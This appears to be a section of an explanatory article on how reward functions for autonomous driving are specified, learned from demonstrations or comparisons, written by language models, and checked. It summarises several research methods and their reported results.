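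The comparison favours learning in two ways. The expert had tuned one set of weights for driving in general, while the program learned separate sets for straight and curvy roads. The researchers also judged both by how close they came to a human path, which the program had been trained to match. They switched off detection of other road users, so the result covers lane position, speed and smoothness but not traffic.

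### Many rewards fit the same driving

A reward of zero everywhere is consistent with anything a driver does, because it makes every way of driving equally good. The maximum-entropy formula rules this reward out, because under that formula a driver with zero reward would pick all three options equally often. Other ambiguities remain. For example, hints built from a potential leave the best policy unchanged, so we cannot tell from that policy whether the reward includes them. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) note in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* that even perfect information about optimal behaviour does not determine the reward.

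Different rewards can explain the same recorded driving, which matters when the car goes somewhere new. Suppose the recordings show drivers meeting red lights only at busy junctions. A reward that penalises running red lights explains why they stopped, and so does one that penalises only crashes. The two rewards would lead to different driving at an empty junction, so recordings made there would distinguish them. Cao and colleagues show more generally that observing behaviour under the same reward in sufficiently different environments can resolve the ambiguity.

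The inferred objective also depends on the assumed link between what people want and what they do. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) stresses that the real link is very complex, so any model of it is likely to be wrong in places. If a driver follows too closely because they are distracted by a phone, the maximum-entropy formula treats this partly as random variation and partly as a preference for small gaps.

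Recordings from many drivers add a further problem, which Koev (2026) explains in *Social Impact Regularization in IQ-Learn*, a master's thesis from Delft: one reward fitted to a mixture of calm and aggressive drivers tends to become an arbitrary average or to favour one group. Koev lets the designer choose how considerate the car should be and pulls the learned reward towards that choice. This makes the decision explicit, but a person again has to make it and define by hand how the car's actions affect its neighbours.

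### Features that never varied

Inverse reinforcement learning can only weight the features it receives. None of DriveIRL's six features covers traffic lights, so its reward has no weight for running a red light.

Including a feature does not help either if its value never varied in the recordings. Suppose the designer adds a third feature to the car-following example, equal to the car's speed on snow and to zero on a dry road, but all the recordings come from dry roads. The feature then adds w₃ × 0 to the reward of every option, so the predicted probabilities are the same whether w₃ is −10, 0 or 10. Fitting the recordings therefore does not move w₃ from its starting value, and that arbitrary value affects how fast the car drives when it snows.

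The same thing happens if the feature is present but equal for every path. If it adds 5 points to each one, the top and bottom of the fraction both gain a factor of exp(5), which cancels.

### Treating the designer's formula as evidence

A handwritten reward has this weakness too, because the designer tested it only in certain situations. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) proposed that a program should treat the reward as evidence of what the designer wanted in those situations and remain uncertain about what the designer wanted in others.

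"Inverse Reward Design" gives the example of a robot whose designer expects it to meet only grass and dirt paths. The designer writes a reward for reaching a target quickly and staying off the grass. The designer doesn't think of lava, so the reward includes no penalty for it, and a robot that follows the reward literally may drive straight into it.

Let d be the weights the designer wrote, M the situations the designer had in mind, and w a possible set of true weights. Let φ(d) be the feature totals the robot would produce in M if it followed d. Then w·φ(d), the sum of each total multiplied by its true weight, measures how good that behaviour really is. The method assumes that designers usually, but not always, write formulas that lead to good behaviour in M. The probability of w, given the designer's formula, is then proportional to

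P(w) × exp(β w·φ(d)) / Z(w)

P(w) is how plausible w was beforehand, and β is how competent the program assumes the designer to be. Z(w) adds up the same exponential for every formula the designer could have written. A set of true weights is therefore plausible if the designer's formula does well under it compared with the alternatives.

In the driving example, M contains only dry roads, so the snow feature is zero in φ(d) and in every term of Z(w). The designer's formula therefore fits a snow weight of −10, 0 or 10 equally well. A program that interprets the formula literally treats the missing snow term as a weight of exactly 0.

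The program then has to act on this uncertainty. Suppose that on a snowy road, driving at the usual speed earns 5 points plus the snow weight, and slowing down earns 3 points.

| Snow weight | Usual speed | Slow down |
|---|---|---|
| −10 | −5 | 3 |
| 0 | 5 | 3 |
| 10 | 15 | 3 |
| Average | 5 | 3 |
| Worst case | −5 | 3 |

A planner that maximises the average reward keeps its usual speed, just as it would if the snow weight were 0, so the uncertainty doesn't affect its driving. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore have the planner draw several plausible sets of weights and choose the path whose lowest reward across those sets is highest. This planner slows down, although nobody specified that snow is dangerous.

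The planner's caution depends on how the designer describes the new feature. If the feature had counted slow driving on snow instead of fast driving, the worst case would have been slowing down, and the same planner would have kept its speed. The researchers tried several reference points for measuring a path. Comparing it with the average features from training worked best, but they expect the right choice to vary with the situation.

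In tests on a small grid, robots that used the method mostly avoided lava that their designer had forgotten to account for. They did so even with no lava detector and only 50 raw measurements of the ground. The method worked less well when the designer's formula relied on a program that sorted the ground into known types.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues did not test the method on driving, where a car would face difficulties that the grid did not have. They point out that a worst-case planner avoids good surprises as well as bad ones. A car might not use a newly painted lane, and stopping on a motorway because of something unfamiliar can cause a crash. The method also handles only rewards that are weighted sums of features. The researchers expected asking the designer further questions to be more useful than caution alone.

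### Proposing the next test

*Assisted Robust Reward Design* (He and Dragan, 2021) describes a program that asks such questions, using a simplified driving task. A car had to merge into the leftmost lane among traffic cones and other cars that kept a constant speed. Its reward was a weighted sum of six features, including speed, distance from the lane centre and closeness to other cars.

After the designer sets the weights for one scene, the program calculates which true weights are still plausible. It then searches for the scene that would narrow them down most. Some of the plausible weights usually lead to bad driving in that scene, so the designer sees a failure during development that might otherwise have appeared on the road. The designer adjusts the weights, and the process repeats.

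In tests with simulated designers whose true weights the researchers knew, the method found good weights faster than choosing scenes at random or choosing the most crowded ones. One of its most useful scenes was a road with only two other cars, where the current reward made the car crash. Crowded scenes can be less useful, even though they look harder, because the designer has often dealt with their problems already.

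He and Dragan then asked 14 robotics experts from their own institution to design rewards over four rounds. No true reward existed for the experts' preferences, so the researchers counted violations of seven rules, such as those against colliding, leaving the road or stopping. The rewards designed with the program's scenes led to the fewest violations.

The program can only propose scenes from a collection that somebody has supplied. If none of them has a slippery road, the designer still will not find out how the reward behaves on one.

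### Asking people to compare drives

People can also judge driving that nobody would want to demonstrate. Shown two drives, they say which is better, and the program looks for weights that make their answers likely. The usual formula is

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(R(B) − R(A)))

This is the maximum-entropy formula with only two options. With weights of 1 and 0.2 in the car-following example, about 80% of the time a person would prefer keeping the distance to closing up.

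Collecting the drives is expensive, and it can be dangerous because the comparisons need to include bad driving. *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill, 2026) avoids this with EARS, a method that uses made-up drives. A dialogue between two language models about the task produces a short list of features. The program then makes up drives as lists of feature totals, such as a certain average speed with a certain average gap. It picks the pairs whose comparison would be most informative and fits the weights to the answers, which again gives a weighted sum.

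The researchers compared EARS with asking a language model to write the whole reward. They tested both on three tasks, including controlling self-driving cars on a highway, with two known rewards to recover for each task. To score a recovered reward, they ranked 500 simulated drives with it and with the known reward, then compared the two rankings. A score of 1 means the rankings agree completely, and 0 means they are unrelated.

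In the highway results below, the language models worked from a written description of the objective. For EARS, a model used it to answer the comparisons. The realistic description is one a careful person might write, and the detailed one came from the known reward's code.

| Known reward | Description | Model writes the reward | EARS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average speed only | Realistic | 0.94 | 0.95 |
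| Average speed only | Detailed | 1.00 | 0.97 |
| Average speed and safe gaps | Realistic | 0.27 | about 0 |
| Average speed and safe gaps | Detailed | 0.17 | 0.20 |

Both methods recovered the reward that had one aim. Neither came close when speed had to be weighed against safe gaps, even with a description based on the code. EARS did much better on this reward when the answers to the comparisons came from the known reward instead of the model, which suggests that comparisons can convey a trade-off if the answers are right. The model's answers were more useful on a task of giving insulin to patients with diabetes, where EARS raised the agreement from 0.27 to 0.85 with the realistic description.

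No people took part in these comparisons. It is unclear whether they could answer them sensibly, since an invented drive may be physically impossible.

### Rewards written by language models

A language model can also revise its reward after seeing how the car drives. In *Orchestrate, Generate, Reflect* (2025), Peng, Xie and colleagues used GPT-4o, a model that accepts images as well as text, to write driving rewards as program code and to choose how much traffic the car should practise in. In each of five training stages, the system produced five versions, trained a car with each one, and kept the best after reviewing test results and video. If the model proposed rewarding something the code did not measure, a human expert decided whether to add it.

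The researchers tested each method on 100 overtaking drives in CARLA. AutoReward and LearningFlow are earlier systems based on language models.

| Method | Who writes the reward | Who chooses the practice traffic | Success in heavy traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | Human expert | Nobody | 62% |
| Training in order of difficulty | Human expert | Human expert | 77% |
| AutoReward, first draft | Language model | Nobody | 48% |
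| AutoReward, after five revisions | Language model | Nobody | 70% |
| LearningFlow | Language model | Language model | 85% |
| Peng and colleagues' system | GPT-4o | GPT-4o | 93% |

Only the ordinary training row and the two AutoReward rows differ from one another solely in the reward. The model's first draft did worse than the expert's reward. The revised version did 8 points better than the expert's, but with 100 drives each, that gap could be due to chance. The full system's much larger lead also reflects its choice of practice traffic and its selection among five versions at every stage.

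Success meant reaching the destination in time without a collision, so the results do not show whether the cars obeyed traffic rules. The model still combined separate terms into one total. In one example, it gave 100 points for arriving and up to 0.05 per step for progress. The model chose these numbers instead of a person, but they still determined how much each aim counted relative to the others.

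In *RELACS*, Çakar, Hamdan and colleagues train a network to score driving from video instead of writing a formula. They recorded expert drives in the CARLA simulator and altered versions in which, for example, the car did not brake. The network's scores had a rank correlation of 0.80 with the simulator's known scores, compared with about 0.1 for two earlier video-based methods. On real clips from YouTube, its average score was 0.92 for expert driving, 0.82 for near crashes and 0.54 for crashes. The small gap between expert driving and near crashes would give a car little incentive to keep a safe distance. The method also still relies on a human definition of infractions, because the network learned to predict an infraction penalty.

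### Checking a reward when no correct one exists

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues could measure agreement with a correct reward because they had chosen one for the test. Real driving has no correct reward to compare with, and even very high agreement would not be enough. Suppose a learned reward ranks 500 drives perfectly, except that it puts the worst drive first. Only 499 of the 124,750 pairs are in the wrong order, so the agreement score is 0.99. But training pushes the car towards the drive with the highest reward, which is the worst one.

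Another way to check a reward is to train a car with it and watch the car drive. This tests the driving that the reward encourages, but it takes a lot of resources, and a bad result may come from poor training instead of a bad reward. Human drivers are also a flawed standard for judging the car, because people roll through stop signs.

Counting violations requires a list of rules, which can be incomplete in the same way as a reward. Some of the drives that He and Dragan's experts rated worst, including several in which the car narrowly missed another vehicle, passed all seven checks. If the researchers could have written a complete set of checks, they could have used it as the objective.

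Designers can still test a learned reward on pairs of drives whose correct order is obvious. A parked car should score higher than one that crashes, and a car that waits at a red light should score higher than one that drives round the end of the stop line. If the reward ranks a pair wrongly, it needs fixing, but a reward that ranks every pair correctly could still fail in situations nobody thought to test.
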